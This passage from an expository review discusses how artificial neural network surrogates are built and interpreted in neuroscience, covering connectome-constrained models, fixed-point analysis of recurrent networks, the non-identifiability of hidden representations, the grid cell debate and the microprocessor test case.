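Neurons might connect simply because they lie close together, so the choice of unconnected neurons for comparison matters. The team traced the axons of 148 neurons and sorted the other recorded neurons into three groups for each one:

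- neurons that received at least one synapse from the axon
- neurons with a dendrite within 5 micrometres of the axon but no synapse
- neurons in the same region whose dendrites never came that close

They then showed the twin 250 new video clips and measured how similarly each pair of neurons responded. Connected pairs responded most similarly, followed by pairs that came close without connecting. This pattern held within V1, within the higher areas and in both directions between them. It also held in responses recorded directly from the mouse, so the basic pattern does not depend on the twin.

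There are two steps at which similarity could matter, and the team modelled them separately. An axon first has to run near a dendrite, and then some of that proximity has to become a synapse. In simplified form, the model for the second step is

log(N / L) = β₀ + β₁ · S

N is the expected number of synapses, L is the length of dendrite that runs near the axon, and S is the similarity of the two neurons. If β₁ is positive, more similar neurons form more synapses for the same L. Synapses are rare even between close neighbours. Pairs in V1 averaged about 1.1 synapses per millimetre of L, so a pair with an L of 50 micrometres would be expected to form about 0.06.

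The next result required the twin, because its readout separates what a neuron responds to (its barcode) from where its receptive field lies. Axons ran further alongside the dendrites of neurons with similar barcodes or nearby receptive fields. For the same amount of proximity, however, only similar barcodes went with more synapses, and in V1 nearby receptive fields went with fewer. The barcodes also predicted connections better than preferred orientation did, even among neurons tuned to orientation.

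One possible explanation is that axons first grow toward the right part of the visual map, and experience then strengthens contacts between neurons that are active together. The data come from a single moment in one adult mouse, so they cannot show the order of events.

The effects are much smaller than "like connects to like" might suggest. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.032 between response similarity and synapse size, a proxy for synaptic strength, so similarity explains 0.1% of the variance in size. That correlation does not seem to fit their P-value of 4 × 10⁻²¹ over 6,608 connected pairs, which would imply one of about 0.12. Even that would explain only 1.3% of the variance, too little to predict the size of an individual synapse.

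Errors in the reconstruction probably hide part of the effect on connection rates. Even in the most fully traced axons, 43% of a typical neuron's branches ended where the tracers could not follow them, not counting branches that left the volume. Some connected pairs are therefore counted as unconnected, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

In three of the four kinds of projection, a neuron's targets resembled one another more than the pairwise rule predicted. To see what like-to-like wiring might be useful for, the team trained an artificial network with 1,000 recurrent units to recognise handwritten digits. The network developed a similar rule during training, and deleting like-to-like connections reduced its accuracy more than deleting random connections of equal strength. Such wiring can therefore be useful in a network, though mouse cortex may have it for other reasons.

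### Building in the wiring

Lappalainen and colleagues assigned every unit in their model of the fly's motion pathways to an identified cell from the start, which avoided the risk that a comparison made after training could show a poor match. Training could change only the overall strength of the connections between each pair of cell types and the time constant and resting potential of each type.

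The network learned to estimate motion without direct information about any cell's activity, so the activity it produced was a prediction for all 64 cell types. These predictions agreed with published recordings on, for example, which cells respond more to light or to dark and which are selective for the direction of motion.

Yet the 50 trained networks disagreed about T4c, the neuron that prefers upward motion in real flies. A toy circuit shows how identical wiring can produce an upward preference, a downward one or neither. A cell receives equal excitation from a lower and an upper point in the visual field, and responds with

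r = max(0, lower + upper − 1.5)

Each input sends a signal of 1 for one time step when a moving spot reaches it. The spot takes one step to travel between the two inputs, so the cell responds only if a delay makes their signals arrive together.

| Input delayed by one step | Response to upward motion | Response to downward motion |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.5 | 0 |
| Upper | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

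The connectome gives the connections but not the delays. Real T4 cells combine their inputs in a more complicated way, but they too depend on timing differences that the connectome does not contain. The task may not determine which cells signal which direction either, since a network can estimate motion well as long as some cells signal each direction.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) simulated a "teacher" network to represent the brain and a "student" network with exactly the same connections, but whose individual neurons had unknown properties. The student's activity often differed from the teacher's, so we may not learn much about what a recurrent circuit does from even a perfect connectome.

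Adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons helped a great deal, because when the student was trained to match those neurons, its other neurons tended to match too. The theory can also identify which neurons would be most informative to record. This is encouraging for connectome projects, because recording a few cells is far easier than recording all of them. However, the results come from simulations in which the student had the right connections and the right kind of equations, neither of which is guaranteed when modeling a real brain.

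The fly model did better than one might expect from this theory, perhaps because it had other constraints. All cells of a type shared their properties, which left few values to learn, and the network had to perform a task that the real circuit is thought to perform. Lappalainen and colleagues also found in simulations that their strategy is more likely to succeed when each neuron connects to only a few others, as is usual in brains.

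### Silencing units during training

Like wiring, the effects of silencing cells can be used to assign model units to cells. Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) used these effects in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, a study of male fruit flies courting females. A male chases the female and sings to her by vibrating a wing, and he adjusts both to what he sees. Much of this visual information passes through visual projection neurons, a set of cell types that link the fly's optic lobe to its central brain.

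The researchers silenced more than a dozen of these types, one at a time, and recorded how the males behaved. They then built a network that predicts the male's movements and song from what he sees. All the visual information has to pass through a narrow layer with one hidden unit for each cell type.

A network trained only on normal flies would have no reason to put the right signal in the right unit. Suppose a male's turning speed is

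r = 2a + b

where a is the female's apparent size and b is her speed. One unit has to carry size and the other speed, but the network predicts r equally well whichever way round they are. The labels on the units would mean nothing.

Knockout training removes this freedom. Whenever the training data come from flies with a certain cell type silenced, the researchers set the corresponding unit to zero. In simplified form, the network minimises

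L = Σₖ Σₜ ‖bₖ(t) − F(sₖ(t); zₖ = 0)‖²

Here k is the silenced cell type, sₖ(t) is what the male sees, bₖ(t) is his behaviour, and F is the network's prediction with unit k switched off. The sum also includes data from normal flies, for which every unit stays on. In the example, if flies without the first cell type turn at a speed of b, only a network that carries size in its first unit can predict their behaviour. If they turn at 2a, the first unit must carry speed.

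To test the match, the team recorded from some of the cell types while flies watched visual stimuli. The corresponding units predicted the cells' responses, even though training had used no neural recordings. This evidence is independent of the behavioural data and is the reason for treating the units as stand-ins for cells.

The network suggested that combinations of projection neuron types, including some that researchers had associated with behaviours unrelated to courtship, guide the male's interactions with the female. A type's contribution to courtship therefore depends on the signals from other types, and the visual feature it responds to most strongly does not explain its role. Earlier work had instead suggested that each type is a separate channel that detects one visual feature and drives one behaviour.

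This conclusion is stronger than one from an ordinary surrogate, because the predicted effects of removing a unit had to match the effects of silencing real cells. But removing one type at a time can miss redundancy. If two types carry the same signal and either is enough, so that r = max(z₁, z₂), silencing one changes nothing. A network that wrongly paired the first unit with a third, so that r = max(z₁, z₃), would fit the data equally well, because removing any one unit would change nothing. Silencing the first two types together in the same flies would distinguish the two possibilities, and researchers could use the network to choose which of the many pairs to try first.

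Setting a unit to zero may also be the wrong model of what happens in the fly, where other cells can compensate for a loss. Each unit represents a whole population of neurons that respond to different parts of the visual field, so matching a unit to a cell type doesn't show what each neuron of that type contributes.

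## Taking apart recurrent surrogates through their dynamics

Matching units to cells is easiest when each type of cell has a recognisable function, but single cells rarely have one in circuits that hold a memory or weigh evidence. These circuits also need a recurrent surrogate. A monkey that has to remember where a light flashed needs neural activity that outlasts the flash, but a feedforward network's output depends only on input within the reach of its filters, which was 40 time steps in the retinal network. In a recurrent network the units feed back on one another, so a pattern of activity can sustain itself long after the stimulus has gone.

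Tuning curves don't help much with such a network. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) studied prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in decisions. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* reports neurons there whose firing depended simultaneously on the animal's coming choice, the current rule and two kinds of visual evidence. The mixtures varied continuously from cell to cell, so the neurons did not form distinct groups. Researchers therefore treat the whole population's activity at one moment as a single point, called the state, and study how it moves.

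### Finding where the activity stands still

A recurrent network with a constant input is a rule that gives the state's velocity ẋ at every state x:

ẋ = F(x)

For a thousand units this rule is impossible to picture, but it becomes simple near a fixed point, where the velocity is zero. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, find fixed points by minimising half the squared speed:

q(x) = ½ ‖F(x)‖²

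Minimising q finds three types of fixed point: stable points, which attract the state from every direction; points that repel it in every direction; and saddles, which attract it in some directions and repel it in others. Running the network forwards would find only the first type, and running it backwards would find only the second. The search starts from many states that the network visits during its task, so it can miss fixed points far from those states.

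Near a fixed point, a small displacement δ changes approximately as

δ̇ = J δ, where Jᵢⱼ = ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ

A displacement along an eigenvector of J with real eigenvalue λ keeps its direction and scales as e^(λt). It decays if λ is negative, grows if λ is positive, and persists if λ is near zero. A pair of complex eigenvalues makes the state rotate.

### Memory, decision and accumulation in two units

Two units that inhibit each other can do all three jobs, depending on the strength m of the inhibition:

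ȧ = −a + h(−m · b)

ḃ = −b + h(−m · a)

Activity is measured from a resting level, so it can be negative. The function h leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips values outside that range. At the resting state (0, 0), J has eigenvalue m − 1 along the direction (1, −1), in which one unit's activity rises as the other's falls, and eigenvalue −m − 1 along (1, 1), in which both rise together.

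With m = 2, the eigenvalues are 1 and −3, so the resting state is a saddle. If the first unit starts slightly ahead, its lead grows until the state reaches (1, −1), and if the second starts ahead, the state ends at (−1, 1). The saddle therefore acts as a decision point between two end states. Both are stable, with eigenvalues of −1, so the network holds the decision after the input has gone.

With m = 1, the eigenvalues are 0 and −2. Every state on the straight line from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) is now a fixed point, and these states form a line attractor. An input of 0.1 to the first unit and −0.1 to the second, lasting three time units, moves the state from (0, 0) to (0.3, −0.3), where it stays, so the network has added up the evidence. An equal input to both units pushes the state off the line, but it soon returns.

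Trained networks rarely have m exactly equal to 1. With m = 0.98, the only fixed point is (0, 0), and the state decays towards it with a time constant of 50 along what was the line of fixed points at m = 1. But q is only 0.0001 at (0.5, −0.5), which is on that line, compared with 0.98 at (0.5, 0.5), which is away from it. Sussillo and Barak therefore also look for slow points, where q is small but not zero. In a task that lasts a few time units, the state barely moves from a slow point, so the point works as well as a fixed one.

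### A trained network with eight memories

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs, which requires eight memories. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory, and most of the rest were saddles with a single unstable direction. To check that the network used a saddle to switch between memories, they gradually increased the size of one pulse. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to the saddle, until it crossed into the next memory.

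Three separate copies of the two-unit circuit with m = 2 would also hold eight memories. They would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points, none with more than three unstable directions. The trained network had two fixed points with four unstable directions, so it was not simply three independent switches. Those two points served no obvious purpose.

Another network learned to output the average of the last two pulses. Storing two continuous values requires a plane of fixed points, and in this network the plane was approximate and made up of slow points. Sussillo and Barak tested their account by replacing the network with a series of linear systems, each linearized around the nearest slow point. The linear version stored a new value with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but moved the old value to its new place less accurately, with an error of 0.074.

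### Choosing between motion and colour

Mante and colleagues used the same approach to study how two macaques ignored irrelevant evidence. The monkeys watched a patch of moving coloured dots. A cue told them whether to judge the direction of motion or the dominant colour, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could have opposite correct answers, depending on the cue. A common explanation was that the brain filters out the irrelevant evidence before it reaches the neurons that make the decision.

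The team recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements. They recorded most of these in separate sessions and combined the data afterwards. They used regression to find directions within the first 12 principal components of the activity that corresponded to choice, motion, colour and the current rule.

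While the dots were on, the state moved steadily along the choice direction. It also moved out along the motion and colour directions, going further when the evidence was stronger, and had returned by the time the dots went off. Irrelevant evidence moved it almost as far along these directions as relevant evidence did. Strong motion under the colour rule pushed the state further along the motion direction than medium motion did under the motion rule, yet it hardly affected the monkey's choice. This is hard to explain if the brain had already filtered out the motion.

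The motion and choice directions also stayed nearly the same under both rules, which counts against two other explanations, in which the rule rotates one direction towards or away from the other. The evidence on colour is weaker. In one monkey, the response to colour looked much like the response to a choice, so the team could not rule out early filtering of colour in that animal.

Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task, specifying the correct answers but not how to reach them. Noisy motion and colour signals entered at full strength under both rules, and a separate input indicated the rule. The network reproduced the main features of the recordings. They explained its behaviour in terms of an approximate line attractor, which accumulates evidence, and a "selection vector", which determines which evidence reaches the line.

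A system with two variables, c for choice and m for motion, shows how a selection vector works:

ċ = k · m

ṁ = −m

A pulse of motion evidence sets m to 1. It then decays to zero, and c ends up higher by k. If k is 1 under the motion rule and 0 under the colour rule, the swing along m is identical in both cases, but the choice moves only when motion is relevant. For any pattern of input i, the final movement along the line is

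s · i

where s is the selection vector, here (1, k). Mathematically, s is the left eigenvector of J with eigenvalue zero, which means that sᵀJ = 0.

The network's connections are the same under both rules. The rule signal moves the state to another region, where the units' response curves have different slopes, which changes J and therefore s. The monkeys' prefrontal activity also occupied separate regions under the two rules, as this mechanism requires.

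### Other mechanisms that fit the same task

A rule can also change how strongly evidence affects a choice by changing the input. If s₁ and i₁ apply when the evidence is relevant and s₂ and i₂ when it is irrelevant, the difference in its effect is

s₁ · i₁ − s₂ · i₂ = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

Here a bar marks the average over the two rules and Δ marks the difference between them. In the example above, the whole effect came from Δs, the change in the selection vector. The other term can produce the same effect from a very small change in the input. Suppose the circuit strongly amplifies a third direction, so that s is (1, 0, 10) under both rules. Motion evidence that arrives as (0, 1, 0.1) when relevant and (0, 1, 0) when irrelevant then moves the choice by 1 and 0, respectively. The input along the motion direction is the same size in both cases.

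*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* uses this reasoning to separate early filtering, in which irrelevant evidence never reaches the decision area, from a change in the input, which is easily confused with it. Its recordings conflict with early filtering but are compatible with a change in the input. It adds that several other studies support early filtering, so that question also remains open.

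*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear models directly to the responses of monkey prefrontal cortex. Two models fitted equally well, one in which the recurrent dynamics changed with the rule and briefly amplified the inputs, and one in which the rule subtly changed the inputs. The 2013 network, from an earlier study that Mante also co-authored, therefore looks like one workable mechanism among several. The second model also indicates how large an effect attention would need to have on activity in sensory areas, so recordings from those areas could help to decide between the two.

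A line attractor may also be too simple a description of the recordings. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) report in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* that prefrontal activity first moves along a straight line as evidence accumulates, then rotates. A line attractor accounts for the straight phase but does not predict the rotation.

### What recurs across thousands of networks

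A single network can mislead, so an obvious remedy is to train many and see what they share. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this for three tasks: the three-input memory, producing a sine wave at a requested frequency, and accumulating whichever of two noisy inputs a cue selects. They combined four network designs, two activation functions (the curve that turns a unit's input into its output), three sizes and four strengths of regularisation. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

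They compared population geometry by keeping the main dimensions of each network's activity and finding the linear transformation that best aligned one network with another. The scores grouped the networks by design and activation function, even though all the trained networks performed the task well. Some trained networks were more similar to untrained networks of the same design than to trained networks of another design. Researchers also use such scores to compare networks with brains, so a good match could partly reflect the choice of units.

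The fixed points were much more consistent. For the memory task, the team turned each network into a graph whose nodes were fixed points and whose links gave the probability of moving from one to another after a small nudge, estimated from 100 runs per point. Networks of every design had very similar graphs, with eight stable points at the corners of a distorted cube and saddles between them. For the sine task, each requested frequency had one fixed point in the middle of the oscillation. Its eigenvalues predicted a frequency close to the requested one, with small differences between designs.

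This is good evidence that some structure follows from the task, so it is reasonable to guess that any circuit that performs the task, including a living one, shares that structure. But the agreement is somewhat overstated. For the memory task, the team discarded networks that did not have the most common number of fixed points. These were fewer than 10% of the total, but they were the most likely to have found another solution. All the networks also learned by some form of gradient descent. The memory network of Sussillo and Barak learned by a different method and had those two extra points with four unstable directions.

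Two networks with the same fixed points can also use different mechanisms, so comparing fixed points alone would not distinguish them. For example, both can accumulate evidence along the same line attractor while one selects evidence by changing s and the other by changing i.

### Dynamical motifs shared between tasks

An animal uses the same circuits for many tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained each network on 15 tasks that combined a few basic operations, such as remembering a direction, sorting it into a category or responding in the opposite direction. One input specified which task to perform. They use the term dynamical motif for the dynamics around a set of fixed points that carry out one such operation.

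Several tasks required the network to remember a direction, and for these it used a ring attractor, a line of near-stable points bent into a closed loop with one point for each direction. To test whether two tasks used the same ring, the team gradually turned the input for one task, u₁, into the input for the other, u₂:

u = (1 − α) u₁ + α u₂

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and recomputed the fixed points at each step. Between the tasks of pointing to a remembered stimulus and pointing away from it, the ring moved smoothly from one position to the other. Between two tasks with little in common, the relevant fixed point jumped. A jump is weaker evidence than a smooth path, because a different route between the two inputs might have avoided it.

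In networks whose units could not have negative activity, each motif depended mainly on its own cluster of units, so the motifs could also be damaged separately. Silencing the cluster for delayed responses impaired the tasks with a delayed response and left the others largely intact. When units could be negative, similar groupings existed but were spread across the units, so silencing a few units would not isolate a motif. How well single-unit methods work can therefore depend on the modeller's choice of activation function.

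The clearest evidence that networks reuse motifs comes from training them on a new task. The team trained networks on two tasks that together contained the operations needed for a third, then froze the existing weights and trained only the input that signalled the third task. These networks learned the third task about as quickly as networks that had been trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that lacked the opposite-direction motif learned it more slowly and less reliably, and networks with no earlier training learned it slowly or not at all.

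Even much larger networks without noise shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the parts that the tasks have in common. None of this work used recordings from animals, and the tasks involved mostly constant inputs and no precisely timed rhythms. Experimenters could look for motifs in a brain by recording neurons while an animal performs several of the tasks, then checking whether the same groups of neurons vary together whenever the tasks require the same operation.

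### How a partial recording can produce a false attractor

Other recurrent surrogates learn to reproduce recorded activity, but even the largest recordings cover a small fraction of the neurons in most cortical circuits. To see how missing neurons affect the dynamics these surrogates learn, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, simulated two circuits that accumulate an input in different ways. One was a line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity passes the signal to the next and no pattern sustains itself.

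They recorded 5% of the neurons in each simulated circuit and fitted a linear model with five internal variables. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both appeared to contain a line attractor. A common score for this is

log₂(τ₁ / τ₂)

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the model's two longest time constants. Researchers have taken a score above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so their slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. This was right for the first circuit and wrong for the second.

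The error arises because a small model has too few variables to form a long chain. If each step lasts 10 milliseconds, a chain of 100 steps can hold a signal for about a second, while a chain of five can hold it for about 50 milliseconds. A model with five variables can match the slow activity only with a self-sustaining pattern. If λ is an eigenvalue of the model's connections, its time constant is 10/(1 − λ) milliseconds, so a memory of one second needs λ = 0.99, whereas every eigenvalue of the simplest chain is zero.

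Circuits with symmetrical connections, including the classic line attractor, did not produce false attractors. But a model with a line attractor looks the same whether or not the circuit has one. In nonlinear networks, fitting a model to a partial recording could also produce extra stable points or repeating cycles that the original network lacked. Qian and colleagues note that several recent studies used models of this general kind to propose line attractors in real brains, for example for accumulating reward.

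They recommend testing such proposals by disturbing the activity directly. If an experimenter pushes the state along a true line attractor, it should stay where it was pushed. In a chain, the disturbance should travel to the end and disappear.

### Measuring the variety of solutions

Refitting a model many times shows how much its solutions vary, but agreement between them doesn't mean they are right. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) used the standard equations for how a neuron produces a spike to test whether models trained on current and voltage recover the neuron's hidden variables and dynamics. Adding current branches to the models made their internal descriptions vary less from fit to fit, but did not establish that they had recovered the dynamics.

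Simulated circuits are useful here because the correct answer is known. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* provides simulated datasets and measures of how well a model captures the dynamics. The datasets include networks trained on the 15 tasks that Driscoll and colleagues used. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) examines an idealised case in which the researcher knows both the equations and how each observed neuron contributes. Even then, the reconstructed dynamics can vary greatly between very sparse samples of neurons, so better methods of fitting would not remove the need for large recordings.

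Wiring information can rule out some wrong solutions, as it did in the fly network. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested this in a simulated zebrafish, where one group of neurons depended on input from another. A model fitted without wiring information largely missed that input and relied on false feedback within the second group. After a disturbance, the model's activity oscillated, while the simulated circuit's died away.

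A second model received a list of which connections between the two groups were possible, without their strengths. It correctly inferred which connections were excitatory or inhibitory and their relative strengths, and it closely reproduced the circuit's recovery from the disturbance. The list was accurate because it came from the simulation. Wiring diagrams of real brains have gaps, and a model that treats a missed connection as absent would have to account for that connection's effects in some other way.

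## Telling structure in the brain from structure in the model

Even if a surrogate predicted the activity of every recorded neuron perfectly, those predictions would not fully determine its internal organisation, because networks with different hidden layers can produce exactly the same outputs.

### The same outputs from different hidden layers

Take a network with two linear layers. The first turns the stimulus s into hidden activity, h = A s, and the second turns that into predicted responses, r = B h. If M is any invertible matrix, then

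r = B h = (B M⁻¹)(M h)

A network with first-layer weights M A and second-layer weights B M⁻¹ makes the same predictions as the original for every stimulus, but its hidden activity is M h instead of h.

Network A from the earlier example of four striped patterns had one unit that responded to vertical stripes and one that responded to fine stripes. Suppose it predicts a neuron's response with readout weights of 1 and 2. We can replace its units with two mixtures, h₁ + 4h₂ and h₁ − 4h₂, and change the readout weights to 0.75 and 0.25:

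| Pattern | Original units | Mixed units | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, fine | 4, 1 | 8, 0 | 6 |
| Vertical, coarse | 4, 0 | 4, 4 | 4 |
| Horizontal, fine | 0, 1 | 4, −4 | 2 |
| Horizontal, coarse | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The predictions are identical, but neither mixed unit is tuned like an original one. The eigenvalues change from 4 and 0.25 to 8 and 8, so the leading dimension holds half of the variance instead of 94%. One researcher could report two specialised units and nearly one-dimensional activity, while another could report mixed tuning and evenly spread activity. No recording of the neuron's responses could show which was right about the brain.

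Linearly decodable information remains linearly decodable after the change. If a probe decodes orientation from h with weights p, a probe with weights (M⁻¹)ᵀp decodes it equally well from M h. In the example, weights of (1, 0) become (0.5, 0.5) and the offset stays at −2. In practice, a probe trained on few examples can do worse on one version, especially if the information lies in a direction with little variance. But Lima and colleagues found a large gap in orientation decoding between two equally accurate twins, which suggests those twins differ by more than a remixing of their units.

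Nonlinearities narrow the freedom. If each hidden unit sets negative values to zero, M can be moved past that step only when

max(0, M z) = M max(0, z) for every z

This holds only if M reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number. The mixture in the table fails because the −4 would become 0 and the predicted response to fine horizontal stripes would rise from 2 to 3.

Rescaling alone can still change the population geometry. Dividing the first original unit by 4 makes the two variances equal, and the readout can compensate exactly. If the core's last step is linear, any mixing is possible again at the input to the readout. Nonlinear networks can also compute the same function with different circuits, like the two compared in the discussion of distillation.

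### Neuron fingerprints across retrained twins

A neuron's readout weights, which serve as its functional fingerprint, depend on how the core happens to arrange its features. In *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex*, Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues (2024) tested whether neurons keep the same fingerprints when a model is retrained. They used the V1 responses of seven mice to natural images and trained each model design three times from different random starting weights.

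The weights themselves were bound to differ between fits, so the team asked whether the same neurons kept similar fingerprints. They sorted the neurons into groups by their 128 readout weights, using anywhere from 5 to 100 groups, and compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index:

ARI = (T − E) / (T_max − E)

T is the number of pairs of neurons that share a group in both fits, E is the number expected by chance, and T_max is the number if the groupings matched perfectly. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With two large groups of equal size, moving a quarter of each group into the other lowers the index from 1 to 0.25.

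The team compared two kinds of readout. For each neuron, the older kind learns a map of the places in the image that affect it, while the newer kind learns a single position, as in the mouse twin of Wang and colleagues. The newer readout predicted responses substantially better, but the older one produced more consistent groups. Even after improvements to the newer readout, the team judged the groups' consistency "still not very high".

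They also measured each model neuron's tuning in every fit. In the table, an error of 0 means two fits agree perfectly. An error of 1 means they differ by about as much as a neuron typically differs from the population average, so the average would predict a neuron's tuning in one fit about as well as the other fit does.

| Readout | Correlation between fits' predictions | Error, orientation tuning | Error, phase invariance | Error, surround suppression |
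|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, with map | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Single position, no penalty | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Single position, strong penalty on weights | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| Single position, penalty adjusted for each neuron | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The networks with the most similar predictions differed most in orientation tuning and surround suppression. The strong penalty had also pushed the tuning curves towards each neuron's mean response, which made neurons look less selective than in other fits. Two fits can therefore make highly correlated predictions for natural images and still give different results in an in silico experiment.

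The strong penalty made the neurons look more clearly clustered when plotted, but the clusters were no more repeatable. Adjusting the penalty for each neuron made them more repeatable without reducing accuracy. Removing redundant features also helped, but only in networks with a penalty. The team could delete a third to a half of the core's channels without making predictions worse, which shows that these networks had many redundant ways to describe the same neuron.

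Fingerprints still have some value. In the MICrONS mouse, neurons with similar barcodes formed more synapses with each other, which would be hard to explain if the barcodes were mostly accidents of training. But a neuron's membership in a particular cluster in one fit is weak evidence of its cell type. Turishcheva and colleagues tested only one kind of core, although they saw no reason to expect others to behave very differently.

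### Different networks with nearly equal predictions

Retraining a single design may understate the variety of possible solutions. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 vision networks as models of human visual cortex. With other factors held constant, convolutional networks predicted brain responses about as well as transformers, and networks trained on images alone did about as well as networks trained to match images with text. The choice of training images made the largest difference.

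The networks' internal representations clearly differed, so Conwell and colleagues suspect that the standard methods for linking networks to brains are too flexible. Part of the problem is that these methods often fit weighted sums, which can undo any invertible mixing of the units. Such a comparison can show whether a network contains suitable features, but not whether it arranges them as the brain does. A similar concern applies to models of human behaviour, where *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) warns that the best-fitting model may not be the right one.

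A more hopeful approach looks for structure that different networks share. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions of activity in networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that recurred across networks were also the most similar to human brain activity measured with functional MRI. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* also reports evidence that shared structure matches human visual cortex better than structure specific to one model.

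A feature that recurs across networks deserves more trust than one found in a single network, but networks can share biases. *Representation Biases* reports that networks represent some features more strongly than others because they are simpler or more common in the training data, and that these biases generally persist when the optimiser or regularisation changes. A dimension could therefore be large in every network because it is easy to learn, in which case its size would be a poor guide to its importance. A match at the scale of voxels also cannot establish that single neurons share the networks' tuning.

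### The dispute over grid cells

The most prominent debate about whether a structure came from the task or from the modellers concerns grid cells. Each of these neurons, found in the entorhinal cortex of rats, fires whenever the animal reaches any point of a triangular lattice across the floor. One theory is that they help with path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its movements.

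In 2018, two groups reported grid-like units in recurrent networks trained on path integration: Cueva and Wei in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*, and Banino, Barry and colleagues in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. The results suggested that the demands of navigation could explain why brains have grid cells.

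Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained networks with many designs and settings, and found that most learned to track position but few developed grid cells. Whether grid cells developed depended heavily on the output the networks were trained to produce. Many had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which fire in particular locations. Grid cells appeared when these targets had a carefully chosen shape, with excitation in the centre and inhibition around it, and tended to disappear when the targets were more varied and realistic.

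An earlier theory by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells through the lens of pattern formation* (2019), shows why the shape matters. In simplified form, the hidden units learn the spatial waves that are strongest in the targets. If a target is a narrow bump of width σ₁ minus a broader bump of width σ₂ with the same total volume, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency k is

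P(k) = e^(−σ₁²k²/2) − e^(−σ₂²k²/2)

A single bump is strongest at k = 0, which is no wave at all. Subtracting the broad bump removes that peak and leaves a maximum at

k² = 4 ln(σ₂/σ₁) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

With a centre width of 12 centimetres and a surround width of 24, the strongest wave repeats every 78 centimetres. Widening the surround to 36 centimetres increases this to about 102. Three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a triangular lattice, which the theory predicts when the units cannot have negative activity. The designer's choice of target therefore sets the spacing of the grid.

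Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* (2022) that their theory already predicted which settings would produce grids, so the failures were expected. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that this supported their point, because the grids came from choices unrelated to path integration.

Both sides accept that the training targets matter, and the theory usefully explains how certain targets lead to a lattice. But the stronger claim that path integration alone explains grid cells fails if networks can integrate paths well without them. To defend that claim, someone would need independent evidence that the brain trains its entorhinal neurons towards targets of the required shape.

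### A microprocessor with a known answer

Researchers can't check what a method finds in a brain against a known right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran early home computers and whose close relative ran the Atari games console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors from its full wiring diagram and treated three video games as its behaviours.

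A good explanation of the chip would describe how it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit and small stores called registers to carry it out. None of the methods led to that description:

- Removing transistors one at a time had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game, which might suggest a "Donkey Kong transistor". In fact, the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game.
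- A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five examples was directly involved in setting it.
- Sorting transistors by their connections produced several apparent types, but the chip has only one physical type.
- Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity, correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. In one game it missed the influence in the other direction.
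- Reducing the activity to six dimensions recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information.

These methods closely resemble those used on surrogates, and researchers had the same complete access to the chip. Having unlimited data and being able to disturb any part did not make up for poor questions. *Neuroscience needs behavior* uses the study in a wider argument about whether researchers can infer the processes behind behaviour by examining the hardware that carries them out.

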